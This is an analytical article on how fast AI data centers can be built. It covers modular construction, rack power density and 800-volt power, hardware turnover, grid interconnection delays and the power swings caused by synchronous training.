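Large cloud companies were already putting up copies of a standard building before the AI boom. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes campuses where each building supports 30 to 50 MW. The model behind the original ChatGPT trained on A100 chips that filled one of Microsoft's standard cloud buildings. A company would need 20 to 33 buildings of 30 to 50 MW each to reach a gigawatt, which would give it plenty of practice in constructing them.

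Repetition can save time at most stages of such a project. Engineers draw the design once. Local officials and the utility still have to approve each site, but they can review a design that already has a record elsewhere. The company can order a hundred identical sets of switchgear before it knows where each will go, then send them to whichever site is ready first. Factories can assemble equipment while crews pour the foundations. The crews get faster and make fewer mistakes with each building. The finance department can budget per gigawatt, the unit Epoch AI and Bernstein use in their cost estimates.

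Johnny Clemmons, an executive at the software company SAP, argues that data centers are better suited to a repeated standard design than most buildings, such as offices and hospitals, because they mainly have to suit machines rather than the people who use them. Power density, cooling, security zones, structural loads and final testing all follow predictable patterns, so a developer could define a one-megawatt module and repeat it. The argument is sensible, but Clemmons gives no measurements of how much time repeating a module saves.

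Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has taken the idea furthest. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post from September 2025, he wrote that OpenAI hopes to build a factory that can produce one gigawatt of AI capacity each week. That would be 52 GW a year from one company, compared with about 30 GW needed for all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $1.6 trillion a year. Altman called the task extremely difficult and said it would take years and need new ideas in chips, power, building and robotics.

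In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean suggest that such a factory could make complete compute halls, with the racks wired and the cooling, power equipment and batteries already in place. (Dwarkesh Patel is the podcast host who interviewed Dylan Patel, and Dean forecasts computing capacity at the AI Futures Project, a research group.) Trucks would deliver the halls in sections, and crews would slide them into position instead of spending 18 months on construction. A company that needed 50 GW might buy a very large piece of land, put the factory on it and produce halls there until the land was full. Or it might build standard 100 MW data centers wherever the grid had spare capacity.

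Patel and Dean favor uniformity across sites, but it doesn't exist yet, and they consider it a goal for the next decade. They compare today's construction to having a mechanic spend months assembling a car in a driveway from parts sent from several countries. They write that each data center is a custom job that takes one to two years. In their scenario of explosive economic growth, the leading company doesn't reach a gigawatt a week until 2036, when AI worldwide would draw twice as much power as the United States now generates.

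Dylan Patel expects a more gradual change and gives a different reason for it, a shortage of skilled workers. Today a factory ships a rack, and electricians, plumbers and network technicians connect it on site. He thinks suppliers, many of them in Asia, will ship larger and larger pieces. One might be a two-megawatt power block that takes in high-voltage alternating current and delivers the direct current the racks need. Another would be an entire row of servers on a single frame, with its networking, cooling and power already connected.

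A two-megawatt block could feed about one and a half of the 1,360 kW rows at Microsoft's Fairwater. A gigawatt of IT power would take 500 blocks, so factories would have to finish about 70 a day to supply a gigawatt a week. That is a modest number compared with car production, though each block contains far more copper and switchgear than a car. Patel also warns that companies that adopt new designs early may face delays, while those that wait will be short of workers.

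### What prefabrication has achieved

Companies already build much of a data center in factories. In *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, a SemiAnalysis article, Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count more than 1,000 sites and 61 GW of capacity that use some form of modular construction. Their definition is loose, and a site with a few factory-wired electrical units can qualify. They expect modular construction to account for more than 30 percent of operating capacity by the end of 2028.

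Prefabrication covers anything that a factory makes and delivers ready to install, including a wall panel. Modular construction is a narrower term for self-contained units that crews bolt together on site. The simplest unit is a skid, a group of components mounted and connected on an open frame. A skid enclosed by walls and a roof is a module.

Bontigui and colleagues divide a data center into the site, the shell and the systems inside. Nobody can make the site in a factory, because crews have to grade the land and pour foundations in it. The shell is easier to prefabricate. When crews cast a concrete building in place, each section has to reach about 75 percent of its design strength before they can pour the next. Factory-made panels avoid that wait, but a two-story building in Virginia that used them still took 18 to 20 months. Builders have saved more time by simplifying the building.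 In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer QTS used bolted steel frames for a 420 MW phase, finishing the frame five months after breaking ground and the buildings at about 11 months.

Meta puts some of its computers in large tents with aluminum frames. Satellite images showed eight of these tents in New Albany, Ohio, by April 2026, nine months after the company announced the plan. Each covers about 125,000 square feet. A tent is faster to put up than a building, but Meta still has to supply it with power and cooling, connect it to the grid and test everything.

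Crusoe's Abilene site is the best-documented case of factory-made parts at this scale. In Building Design+Construction's *What hyperscale data centers teach the construction industry*, one of the site's builders says a factory made more than 600 finished wall panels in about two months, and crews installed them in as little as seven days instead of the usual eight weeks. Mechanical and electrical equipment arrived on skids. Bontigui and colleagues report slower installation at the same site, with about 672 panels per building and 15 to 20 installed per day, which works out to 34 to 45 days. The seven-day figure may be a best case or cover only part of the walls.

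Even with all these factory-made parts, Abilene needed about 9,500 workers at the peak and 5,000 to 6,000 on a typical day. Crusoe raised wages by 30 percent to attract them.

Most of the remaining savings are inside the building, and the electrical equipment is the best place to find them because it has many parts in a well-defined order. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that if only the power equipment, about 26 percent of the build by content, is assembled in a factory, a hall is ready for computers in 13 months instead of 16.7 and costs about 5 percent less. Most of the time saved comes from installing mechanical and electrical systems, which takes 2.5 months instead of 5.5. Amazon's Project Houdini does much of the data hall's fitting-out in a factory, which shortens the wait before servers go in from months to weeks.

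Suppliers advertise much larger savings. Nvidia claims that its MGX system, a set of standard rack parts, lets server manufacturers cut deployment from 12 months to less than 90 days, because a factory can assemble about 80 percent of the components in advance, including metal power bars, cold plates and cables. This claim is about how quickly a rack reaches the customer, who could still wait two years for a building to put it in. People sometimes quote the figure as though it applied to data centers.

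Flex, a contract manufacturer, claims that its prefabricated designs allow deployment up to 30 percent faster and shorten an average timeline of one year to as little as six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Flex unveils highly integrated data center reference designs* (2025). The second figure is a 50 percent cut, so the two probably describe different things. Suppliers have a strong commercial interest in these claims. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, can sell about $7 million of it per megawatt in modular form, compared with about $3.5 million before.

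Bontigui and colleagues tested such claims by estimating the costs and schedule from the bottom up. They conclude that a fully modular approach lowers the capital cost per megawatt by about 8 percent and shortens construction by about 36 percent, or seven to nine months. At that rate, a project of 19 to 25 months would take 12 to 16. This is the most useful estimate available, but it comes from a model rather than a comparison of finished sites, and several suppliers and developers contributed to the research.

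The saving looks small beside the goal of a gigawatt a week, but a high rate of construction doesn't require each project to be quick. A company can work on many sites at once, and the amount under construction at any time is the weekly rate multiplied by the number of weeks each project takes:

- At 22 months (about 95 weeks) per project, one gigawatt a week means 95 GW under construction.
- At 14 months (about 60 weeks), it means 60 GW.

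Patel and Dean use a workforce of 5,000 for Abilene's 1.2 GW, or about 4,200 people per gigawatt. At that ratio, the slower schedule needs almost 400,000 workers at a time and the faster one about 250,000. Prefabrication should also reduce the number per gigawatt, so 250,000 is probably too high for a company that used it fully. Electricians do 30 to 40 percent of the hours on a data center, according to Bontigui and colleagues. A workforce of 250,000 would therefore include 75,000 to 100,000 electricians for one company, around a tenth of the 800,000 in the United States. The article already projects a shortage of electricians in 2027.

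### What other kinds of projects suggest

If standard units make construction more predictable, the effect should be visible outside the data center industry. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected the budgets and final costs of about 16,000 completed projects in 136 countries. Of the projects he and his co-author Dan Gardner discuss in their book, 91.5 percent went over budget, over schedule or both, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business.

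The averages differ enormously by project type. The energy project averages below come from Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, and the IT average comes from Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| IT projects | 73% |
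| Fossil fuel power plants | 16% |
| Wind farms | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar farms | 1% |

Flyvbjerg's explanation is that a solar farm repeats the same panel many thousands of times, while engineers design much of a nuclear plant or a dam for one location. Oxford's Saïd Business School reports that he makes the same argument about the Madrid Metro, which used a modular station design and was built faster and more cheaply than the industry average. Boston University researchers found a similar ranking in their own set of 662 energy projects from 83 countries. More than 60 percent went over budget, with nuclear power the riskiest type and solar the least risky, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

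Flyvbjerg has not published an average cost overrun for data centers. The nearest category by name is IT projects. Only about 41 percent of them go over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear plants, according to Percival in *When IT Projects Go Wild*. But 18 percent of IT projects overrun by more than half, and those cost on average 453 percent more than planned. These projects account for all of the 73 percent average overrun, so the rest must have come in roughly 10 percent under budget on average.

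In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found that the overruns follow a power law, in which the share of projects with an overrun larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−α when *x* is large. For IT, α is about 0.92, so an overrun twice as large is only about 1.9 times as rare (2^0.92), and the biggest failures add more to the total than the smaller ones do. Because α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, and the 73 percent could rise a great deal as researchers add projects. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2026), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues compared 23 types of project and found that only IT lacked a finite average overrun. They suggest custom design and hasty decisions as causes and modularity as a remedy, but their data don't test that explanation.

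The fact that a data center is full of computers doesn't justify applying these numbers to it. The usual explanations for trouble in IT projects include changing goals, staff who resist a new system and software whose progress nobody can see. Progress on a data hall is easy to see. Its owner also buys the chips, which are around two thirds of the cost, as finished products, so a 30 percent overrun on everything else would add only about 10 percent to the total.

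The comparison with solar farms also has problems. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes an older study in which the average solar project had a capacity of 39 MW and the average nuclear plant 987 MW. Small projects may have smaller overruns because they are small, and the largest AI sites are as big as nuclear plants. Nuclear plants also face safety rules that solar farms and data centers don't, so modularity can't explain all of the difference in overruns.

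A solar farm can also start selling power when only part of it is finished. With 90 percent of its panels connected, it produces about 90 percent of its full output. A data center can open hall by hall, as Abilene has, but each hall needs its transformers, cooling and network before any of its racks can work, so a late transformer delays the hall however uniform the racks are.

Flyvbjerg's averages also measure money, while AI companies care more about time. In Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and networks for a gigawatt of IT power cost their owner about $6.2 billion a year, or about $520 million for each month they sit unused because the building isn't ready. A project could therefore stay on its construction budget and still be very expensive because it finished late.

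## The view that the hardware changes too fast to be standard

Copying a design saves time only if the design still suits the chips when construction finishes. Max Smolaks, a research analyst at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers for reliability, thinks racks are becoming less alike. According to Data Center Frontier's *Uptime Institute's Max Smolaks*, he argues that racks are growing taller, heavier and more specialized, and that at 200 to 300 kW, putting everything in one cabinet becomes impractical. Processors would go in one rack, power equipment in another and network switches in a third.

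Google has a similar problem as a buyer. Ranganathan and Vahdat write in *Agile AI architectures* that each generation of accelerators has its own requirements for power, racks, networks and cooling, and that new generations are arriving more often. Three rack sizes, three cooling systems and two supply voltages can be combined into 18 hall designs, and engineers have to design and maintain every combination they use. Ranganathan and Vahdat want data centers to be "fungible", so that an owner could reuse one generation's building for the next and decide late in construction which machines to install.

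According to Chris Osian in Lightwave's *The death of the cookie-cutter data center*, a data center takes 18 to 36 months to plan and build, while new GPUs come out every one to two years. Switchgear and large transformers can take 18 months to arrive, so the owner has to order them before knowing exactly what they will power. Four or five years ago, the last phase of a five-phase project copied the first. Osian writes that successful operators now fix the design of only the first two phases. Some customers ask to change the plugs on their busways two or three months before delivery, and others buy the highest-capacity equipment available in case they need it later.

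Osian works for Starline, which makes busways, and doesn't say how many projects follow the two-phase rule, so the rule is better treated as one supplier's experience than as an industry average.

### Power per rack

Designers put more power in each rack because chips close together can exchange data faster. *800 VDC Architecture*, an Nvidia white paper, argues that connecting more GPUs in one fast group lowers the cost and energy of each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model processes).

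*1,000 homes of power in a filing cabinet* (Long, 2025) describes how the power used by each rack has grown. Racks of ordinary servers used 5 to 15 kW. The eight-GPU servers that companies rushed to install after ChatGPT's release in 2022 raised this to 20 to 40 kW, and the NVL72 then raised it to about 130 kW. Nvidia plans later generations at 330 and 570 kW, and eventually up to 1 MW, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production*.

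Cooling has to change first. The NVL72 already has cold plates on its chips, but these remove only 60 to 80 percent of the heat, according to AMD's *Data Center Design Guide*. In a 130 kW rack, that leaves 26 to 52 kW for air to remove, which is just about manageable. A 1 MW rack would leave 200 to 400 kW, so its designers would have to bring liquid to nearly every part. Liquid-cooled halls also need a different kind of load bank, the machine that crews use to imitate the servers' heat when they test a hall before the computers arrive.

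The floor is another limit. Many older halls have raised floors, with cables and cold air underneath. AMD considers these impractical when racks weigh more than 6,500 pounds (about 2,950 kg) and prefers concrete slabs for dense AI halls. On a slab, the cables and cooling pipes have to run overhead, so an owner converting an older hall has to reroute much of what ran under the floor, as well as support the extra weight.

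### Why low voltage fails at a megawatt

The current in a wire equals the power divided by the voltage, or I = P/V. Inside an NVL72, metal bars distribute power at about 54 volts. The table shows the current that racks of different sizes would need at that voltage and at 800 volts.

| Rack | Power | Current at 54 V | Current at 800 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 10 kW | 185 A | 13 A |
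| Eight-GPU servers | 40 kW | 741 A | 50 A |
| GB200 NVL72 | 132 kW | 2,444 A | 165 A |
| Nvidia's 330 kW generation | 330 kW | 6,111 A | 413 A |
| Nvidia's 570 kW generation | 570 kW | 10,556 A | 713 A |
| Megawatt rack | 1,000 kW | 18,519 A | 1,250 A |

The NVL72 was already close to the practical limit. XPU.pub's *Nvidia racks using 800 V* reports that the NVL72's bars heated up when they carried more than 2,000 amperes. Delivering a megawatt at 54 volts takes almost 15 times as much current as at 800 volts. Because losses rise with the square of the current, the same bar would waste about 220 times as much power at 54 volts.

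Engineers could use thicker bars, but Nvidia estimates that a 1 MW rack would need up to 200 kg of copper. A gigawatt of such racks would need up to 200 tonnes. At very roughly $10 a kilogram, the copper would cost about $2 million, which is tiny compared with the price of the chips.

Space is the bigger problem, because the power equipment alone would overfill the cabinet. An NVL72 has eight power shelves that can reliably supply 132 kW in total, so a megawatt would take about 60 shelves of the same kind. Nvidia's figure for the power shelves is up to 64 rack units (one unit is 1.75 inches, the height of a thin tray). All the compute trays, switch trays and power shelves in an NVL72 take up 35 units.

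Nvidia's solution is to convert power to 800-volt direct current outside the compute rack and keep it at that voltage until it is close to the chips. In Kyber, the company's design for much denser racks, a converter beside each GPU lowers the voltage from 800 to about 12 in one step, according to Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*.

Nvidia plans to introduce the new voltage in stages:

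- From the second half of 2026, a power rack beside the compute racks takes the building's existing alternating current and converts it.
- In 2027, a larger unit at the end of a row will supply up to 2 MW through an overhead busway, which frees the space that power racks take up.
- Later, blocks of 4.8 MW will supply whole halls. By about 2029, Nvidia wants solid-state transformers, which use electronic switches, to turn the site's medium-voltage supply directly into 800-volt direct current.

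Direct current at this voltage also needs new safety equipment. Alternating current drops to zero many times a second, which helps put out electric arcs. Direct current doesn't drop to zero, so the shared specification requires arc detection, constant insulation monitoring and connectors that can't be pulled apart under load. Miller (2026), in *Tech Titans Outline Their Vision for 800 VDC*, expects the change to be gradual because it requires upgrading some of a data center's most critical components.

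### What is shipping in late 2026

Nvidia's newest rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72. The company said on December 1 that it was shipping more than 1,000 a month, or 72,000 GPUs (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue in the latest quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), so most of the revenue still came from other products, including the previous generation, Blackwell.

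StorageReview links Vera Rubin to the 330 kW generation, but the racks probably use less. Foxconn's estimate of 3,557 Vera Rubin racks per gigawatt, mentioned earlier, works out to 281 kW per rack if nothing else on the site uses power. Dividing by 1.14 for networking and by 1.3 for cooling and other overhead gives about 190 kW. If Foxconn meant a gigawatt of IT power, the division by 1.3 doesn't apply, and each rack uses about 250 kW. The 330 kW may be the most that the power equipment can supply.

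Despite the extra power, the cabinet has changed little. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes it as the second generation of Oberon, the rack design Nvidia introduced with the GB200. Wccftech reports that several components are the same as in Blackwell racks, which makes it easier for factories to switch over.

Racks near a megawatt are not on sale yet. In 2025 Long expected Nvidia's Kyber rack to arrive in 2027 at 600 kW. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported a delay to 2028, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans had not changed.

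The reported cause is the midplane, a circuit board that connects the compute trays to the switch trays. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料* (龙) describes a 78-layer board that manufacturers are struggling to make. Connecting the trays with copper instead would take more than 20,000 cables per rack. Nvidia had also planned a stopgap that joined two Oberon racks back to back, but SemiAnalysis says the company canceled it after cloud companies objected to its odd layout and maintenance needs. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to sell more ordinary Oberon racks instead.

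If SemiAnalysis is right, a rack design from 2024 will remain Nvidia's main product until 2028, through at least two generations of chips. That is longer than the 2025 forecasts implied, and it would give builders more time to reuse a data hall design. But power per rack is still rising, so halls with the same rack design may still need different wiring and pipes.

### How the vendors' racks differ

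The largest chip designers also disagree about how to connect their chips. Each links its chips into "scale-up" groups, within which chips exchange data many times faster than they can with the rest of the cluster.

| Designer | Scale-up group | How the chips connect |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 72 GPUs in one rack | Switches join every GPU to every other |
| AMD | 72 GPUs in one rack, in the system it calls Helios | Switches, as in Nvidia's design |
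| Google | 8,000 to 9,000 TPUs across many racks | Each chip connects to six neighbors and passes messages along |
| Amazon | Between Nvidia's and Google's in design | A mixture of switches and links to neighbors |
| Huawei | 384 chips across 16 racks, in its CloudMatrix 384 | Switches and optical fiber |

Google's arrangement allows very large groups of chips, but messages between distant chips have to pass through others, which can hold up traffic. Dylan Patel expects Nvidia, Google and Amazon to move toward a compromise called a dragonfly, which fully connects the chips within each cluster and links the clusters more sparsely.

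Racks are also becoming more specialized within a single company's range. The Vera Rubin platform has seven kinds of chip and five kinds of rack, according to Philpot, in *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72*. One of these racks, the Groq 3 LPX, is for inference, or running a finished model for users. Reading a long prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer token by token depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, so different hardware can suit each step. In December 2026 Nvidia also agreed to combine its GPUs with Cerebras's processors, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, to speed up inference for AI agents, according to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破*. Agents also need more ordinary CPUs, because they run programs, search files and use websites between calls to the model, and Nvidia sells racks of CPUs for this work.

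This variety causes fewer problems for software than for buildings. Anthropic runs its models on several generations of Nvidia GPUs and on Trainium chips and TPUs, according to Patel. But a TPU tray can't go in an Nvidia rack, and replacing a whole rack with another vendor's may require new pipes, plugs and floor positions. AMD's guide, for instance, recommends cabinets 21 inches wide inside instead of the traditional 19, with a double-width version for the largest accelerators.

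The transformers, main switchgear and chillers are easier to reuse, since they supply power and remove heat in bulk whichever chips are installed. The number of racks they can support depends on how much power each rack draws. One of Microsoft's 1,360 kW rows at Fairwater can power nine racks at 140 kW, seven at 190 kW, or a single megawatt rack.

### Chips that age faster than their buildings

Owners usually plan to replace AI chips after about five years and to keep the building for 12 to 20. Epoch AI's model implies a similar gap. Its yearly costs are 24 cents per dollar of servers and 13 cents per dollar of building. At 8 percent interest, those payments would pay off the servers in a little over five years and the building in about twelve. A building therefore has to house two to four sets of chips, but its designers know only the first set's requirements.

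Long warns that investors may be overestimating what these buildings will be worth later. A hall designed for very dense racks may be of little use for ordinary cloud computing if demand for AI falls, and rising power density could make it obsolete for AI as well. He expected Kyber to end the refitting of older data centers.

An owner who had to write off everything except the servers after five years would face a large but bearable loss. In Epoch AI's model, the building, land and utility works for 1 GW of IT power cost $12 billion. Paying that off in five years at 8 percent interest would cost about $3.0 billion a year instead of $1.6 billion, raising the site's total yearly cost by about 17 percent. The actual increase should be smaller, because the land and the grid connection would keep much of their value.

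Chips can also stay in service longer than planned, because owners have good reason to keep old ones running while new ones are scarce. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. He has seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour to use H100s that were already about two years old for another two or three years. Electricity, including for networking and cooling, costs only about 17 cents per GPU-hour at the H100 server's full rated power and Epoch AI's average industrial price.

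A shortage of power has the opposite effect. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces ten times as many tokens as Blackwell from the same amount of electricity. If that is roughly true, a company that can't get more power could earn more by removing working chips and using their power for new ones. How soon a hall needs refitting therefore depends on whether chips or electricity is harder to get.

### Failures in new hardware

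New racks also need a lot of repair work. Patel estimates that technicians have to pull about 15 percent of installed Blackwell GPUs, which would be about 11 in every 72-GPU rack, or 7,500 in an Abilene building with 50,000. He doesn't say how many of these only need plugging back in. His company tests more than 40 cloud providers, so he has a broad view of the problem, but he doesn't break the estimate down by provider or hardware age.

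According to Patel, some providers take six months to get GPUs into service, while others are much faster. Six months is a tenth of a five-year life, and he considers it the most valuable tenth because chips are scarcest now. Elon Musk has argued that GPUs fail much less after an initial period. If so, a company that adopts every new generation immediately will spend more of its time in the early months, when failures are most common. A company that keeps installing the same rack design can also reuse its spare parts and repair procedures.

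Patel says the optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the fiber between racks, fail more often than the GPUs. Technicians have to unplug, clean and reconnect them throughout the cluster's life.

### Keeping the connections fixed while the contents change

A data center can be standard without having identical racks. A wall socket works with appliances its designers never saw, because the plug and the voltage stay the same. Ranganathan and Vahdat likewise want data centers to have agreed connections for power, cooling and networks, and agreed limits on the size and weight of a rack.

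Much of this work is done through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs. Progress is fastest on power. Google worked with OCP partners on a separate power rack called Mt. Diablo, which uses one conductor at +400 volts and another at −400, a difference of 800 volts. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have since worked together on the 800-volt design. They published a white paper in March 2026 and version 0.3 of a specification for solid-state transformers in July. More than 80 companies are building products to the design, according to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. The specification is only at version 0.3, so details may still change, and many of the products are not yet in use.

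Nvidia says its 800-volt power rack needs no changes to a building's electrical system, so owners of existing sites won't lose their investment. The wiring can stay, but the rack can't add capacity. A hall with 9.6 MW for its computers still has 9.6 MW, and its cooling pipes may be too small to cool several hundred kilowatts in one spot.

Cooling standards are less advanced. Google published the design of its Project Deschutes cooling unit, and seven suppliers, including Vertiv and Delta, showed equipment based on it. But Ranganathan and Vahdat list standard cooling connections and common layouts for rented data centers as work the industry still has to do. There are at least two families of cabinet design, the OCP's Open Rack and Nvidia's MGX. Nvidia uses MGX for every rack in the Vera Rubin system, so its inference and networking racks share a frame even though their contents differ.

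Buyers have some power to keep designs uniform. If SemiAnalysis's account of the canceled double rack is correct, cloud companies have already made Nvidia drop a layout that didn't suit them. Builders can also standardize a unit larger than the rack, such as the row. A 2 MW row could hold fourteen racks of 140 kW or two of 1 MW, if the builder sized the pipes and floor for the denser racks. Osian's customers do something similar by buying more capacity than they need, though they pay for it in advance.

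Nvidia and Foxconn plan to go further and ship seven Vera Rubin racks in a container with their cooling already installed. Nvidia says this could cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days on a site that is ready. Foxconn's figure is 3,557 racks per gigawatt, so a company would need about 500 of these containers for a gigawatt, as well as a site with enough power to run them.

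## The view that the electricity grid sets the pace

Nvidia currently ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. Foxconn counts 3,557 racks in a gigawatt, so Nvidia needs about three and a half months to ship a gigawatt's worth. Connecting a gigawatt of new demand to the American grid often takes years. People who think the grid sets the pace argue that this delay limits how fast AI capacity can grow. If they are right, faster rack production and factory-made halls will mostly lead to more equipment waiting for power.

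Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the best-known example on the BG2 podcast around the start of November 2025. He said Microsoft's biggest problem was power rather than a surplus of chips, and that it could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He went on to say that he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings that already have power and cooling. Slow construction can cause that shortage as easily as a slow utility can, though people usually quote the remark as evidence about the grid. The remark is also more than a year old, and companies have since been paying high prices for used H100s, so few working chips are likely to be in storage now.

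In the Works in Progress article *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, Gillett (2026) argues that the United States has enough energy but has difficulty connecting so many new data centers and power plants to the grid. Most grid operators study connection requests in the order they arrive, so a valuable project can wait behind a less important one. The IEA likewise reports that the number of planned data centers is straining planning and regulatory systems and delaying grid connections.

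The grid can't have been an absolute limit so far, because the power that AI data centers need has roughly doubled every year. Companies have found places with spare capacity, and some generate their own electricity. But each new site uses up some of that capacity, and the sites are getting bigger.

### From application to first power

A developer first applies to the local utility, stating how much power it needs, where and when. In much of the country, a regional grid operator then has to plan for the new demand. The largest such operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. According to PJM (2026), its utilities submit the projects they expect, and it reviews once a year how likely those projects are to go ahead. PJM has no queue for large customers.

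Next, engineers simulate the grid with the new site connected. They look for lines and transformers that would overload and places where the voltage would leave its normal range. They repeat the simulation with one piece of equipment missing, because the grid has to keep working when something fails. Suppose the site needs a gigawatt and each line near it can carry 600 MW. Two lines would be enough on an ordinary day, but if one failed the other would overload, so the site needs three.

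If the studies find a problem, the utility has to upgrade the network, sometimes far from the site. It may have to add a transmission line, which requires land, permits and construction. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four American grids and found that data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, or 38 percent. The figure helps explain why regulators now want applicants to commit money earlier.

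The site needs its own substation too. A one-gigawatt site would need about 14 of the 80 MVA transformers described earlier, plus spares. Finally, the utility tests the protective equipment and energizes the substation. The site then draws more power in steps as its halls open.

### How long the steps take

The most often quoted waiting times are for power plants, not data centers. The median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023, according to Gillett. Plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to starting commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab research cited by Osmonbekov (2026) in *AI wants electricity now*. These waits can affect data centers indirectly, since a utility may need a new plant before it can serve a new site.

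Data centers' waits for power are harder to measure because each utility handles its own requests. Kathryn Burke, who works on energy at the insurance firm Marsh, says developers typically ask for power within two years. She expects 50 to 60 percent of projects to wait longer than the one to two years that companies hope for. Her figure is one specialist's judgment rather than a count of late projects, though she does see many of them.

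In PJM, studies of new power plants and of service for large customers take about two years. In November 2026 PJM (2026) proposed a process called Fast Energization that would take one year. PJM acknowledges that generation and transmission are both growing too slowly, and that the speed of the studies is the part its planners can influence.

Equipment takes time as well. Switchgear and large transformers can take 18 months, as Osian noted, and the IEA reports that transformer supplies tightened over the past year. A data center's owner can order its own equipment during the studies. The utility is less free to order early, because it doesn't know which upgrades it needs until the studies finish.

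Suppose a project needs two years of studies and then waits 18 months for a transformer, so installation can't begin for 42 months. Halving the study time would shorten the total by only 29 percent, to 30 months. Utilities could save more time by keeping standard transformers in stock, and that uniformity would help the grid as much as the data center.

The industry also has less practice at building than it once did. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that American utilities went about 25 years with little growth in demand. Gramlich doesn't expect widespread blackouts, because utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't reliably serve. Some data centers will wait years for full service or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain.

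### Energy, wires and the peak hour

Gillett claims that America has enough electricity, while PJM complains of a shortage of generation. Both can be right, because a grid can have plenty of energy over a year and still run short at certain hours or in certain places.

Take an imaginary grid with 100 GW of power plants. Its customers use 60 GW on average, but 97 GW on a few hot afternoons. Over a year:

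- The plants could generate 100 × 8.76 = 876 TWh.
- Customers use 60 × 8.76 ≈ 526 TWh.
- A new data center drawing a steady 5 GW would use 5 × 8.76 ≈ 44 TWh.

The plants could supply the data center's yearly energy eight times over. But on the hottest afternoons demand would reach 102 GW, 2 GW more than they can produce. What this grid lacks is capacity at the peak hour. It could build more plants, or it could find customers willing to cut their draw for a few hours. (Real grids also need a reserve for breakdowns, so they would run short earlier.)

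A shortage of power lines is a separate problem. If the lines into the data center's area are already full, the site can't get its 5 GW even at three in the morning, when half the power plants are idle. New lines or a different site would help, but new plants on the far side of the full lines wouldn't.

PJM is worried about meeting peak demand as well as about power lines. It expects demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centers, according to the American Public Power Association. In 2025, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, projected that summer peak demand across North America would grow by more than 224 GW in ten years. That was 69 percent more growth than it had projected a year earlier.

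PJM proposed that utilities bring enough new capacity to match the peak demand of their new large customers. In an emergency, areas whose utilities fell short would have to cut demand before PJM called on the customers it pays to cut theirs. The rule would have covered sites of at least 50 MW that opened after June 1, 2027, according to Power Magazine. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, rejected most of the plan. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

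### When thousands of chips pause together

A site still affects the grid after it is connected, and uniformity can be a disadvantage here. In synchronous training, all the chips calculate at the same time, drawing close to their maximum power, then exchange results at the same time, drawing much less.

Grids normally benefit from customers acting independently. If the power draw of *N* machines varies independently, the variation in their total draw, as a share of that total, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. If 50,000 GPUs, the number in one Abilene building, each vary by 40 percent, their total varies by 40 ÷ √50,000 ≈ 0.2 percent when they vary independently, but by the full 40 percent when they move in lockstep. Identical chips answering unrelated user questions don't cause this problem, because nothing makes them pause at the same moment.

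If GPUs draw 41 percent of a site's power, the share given earlier, they draw about 410 MW on a gigawatt site. If they all work on one training job and fall to a fifth of full power during each exchange, the site's draw drops by about 330 MW, a third of the total, and then rises again. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand.

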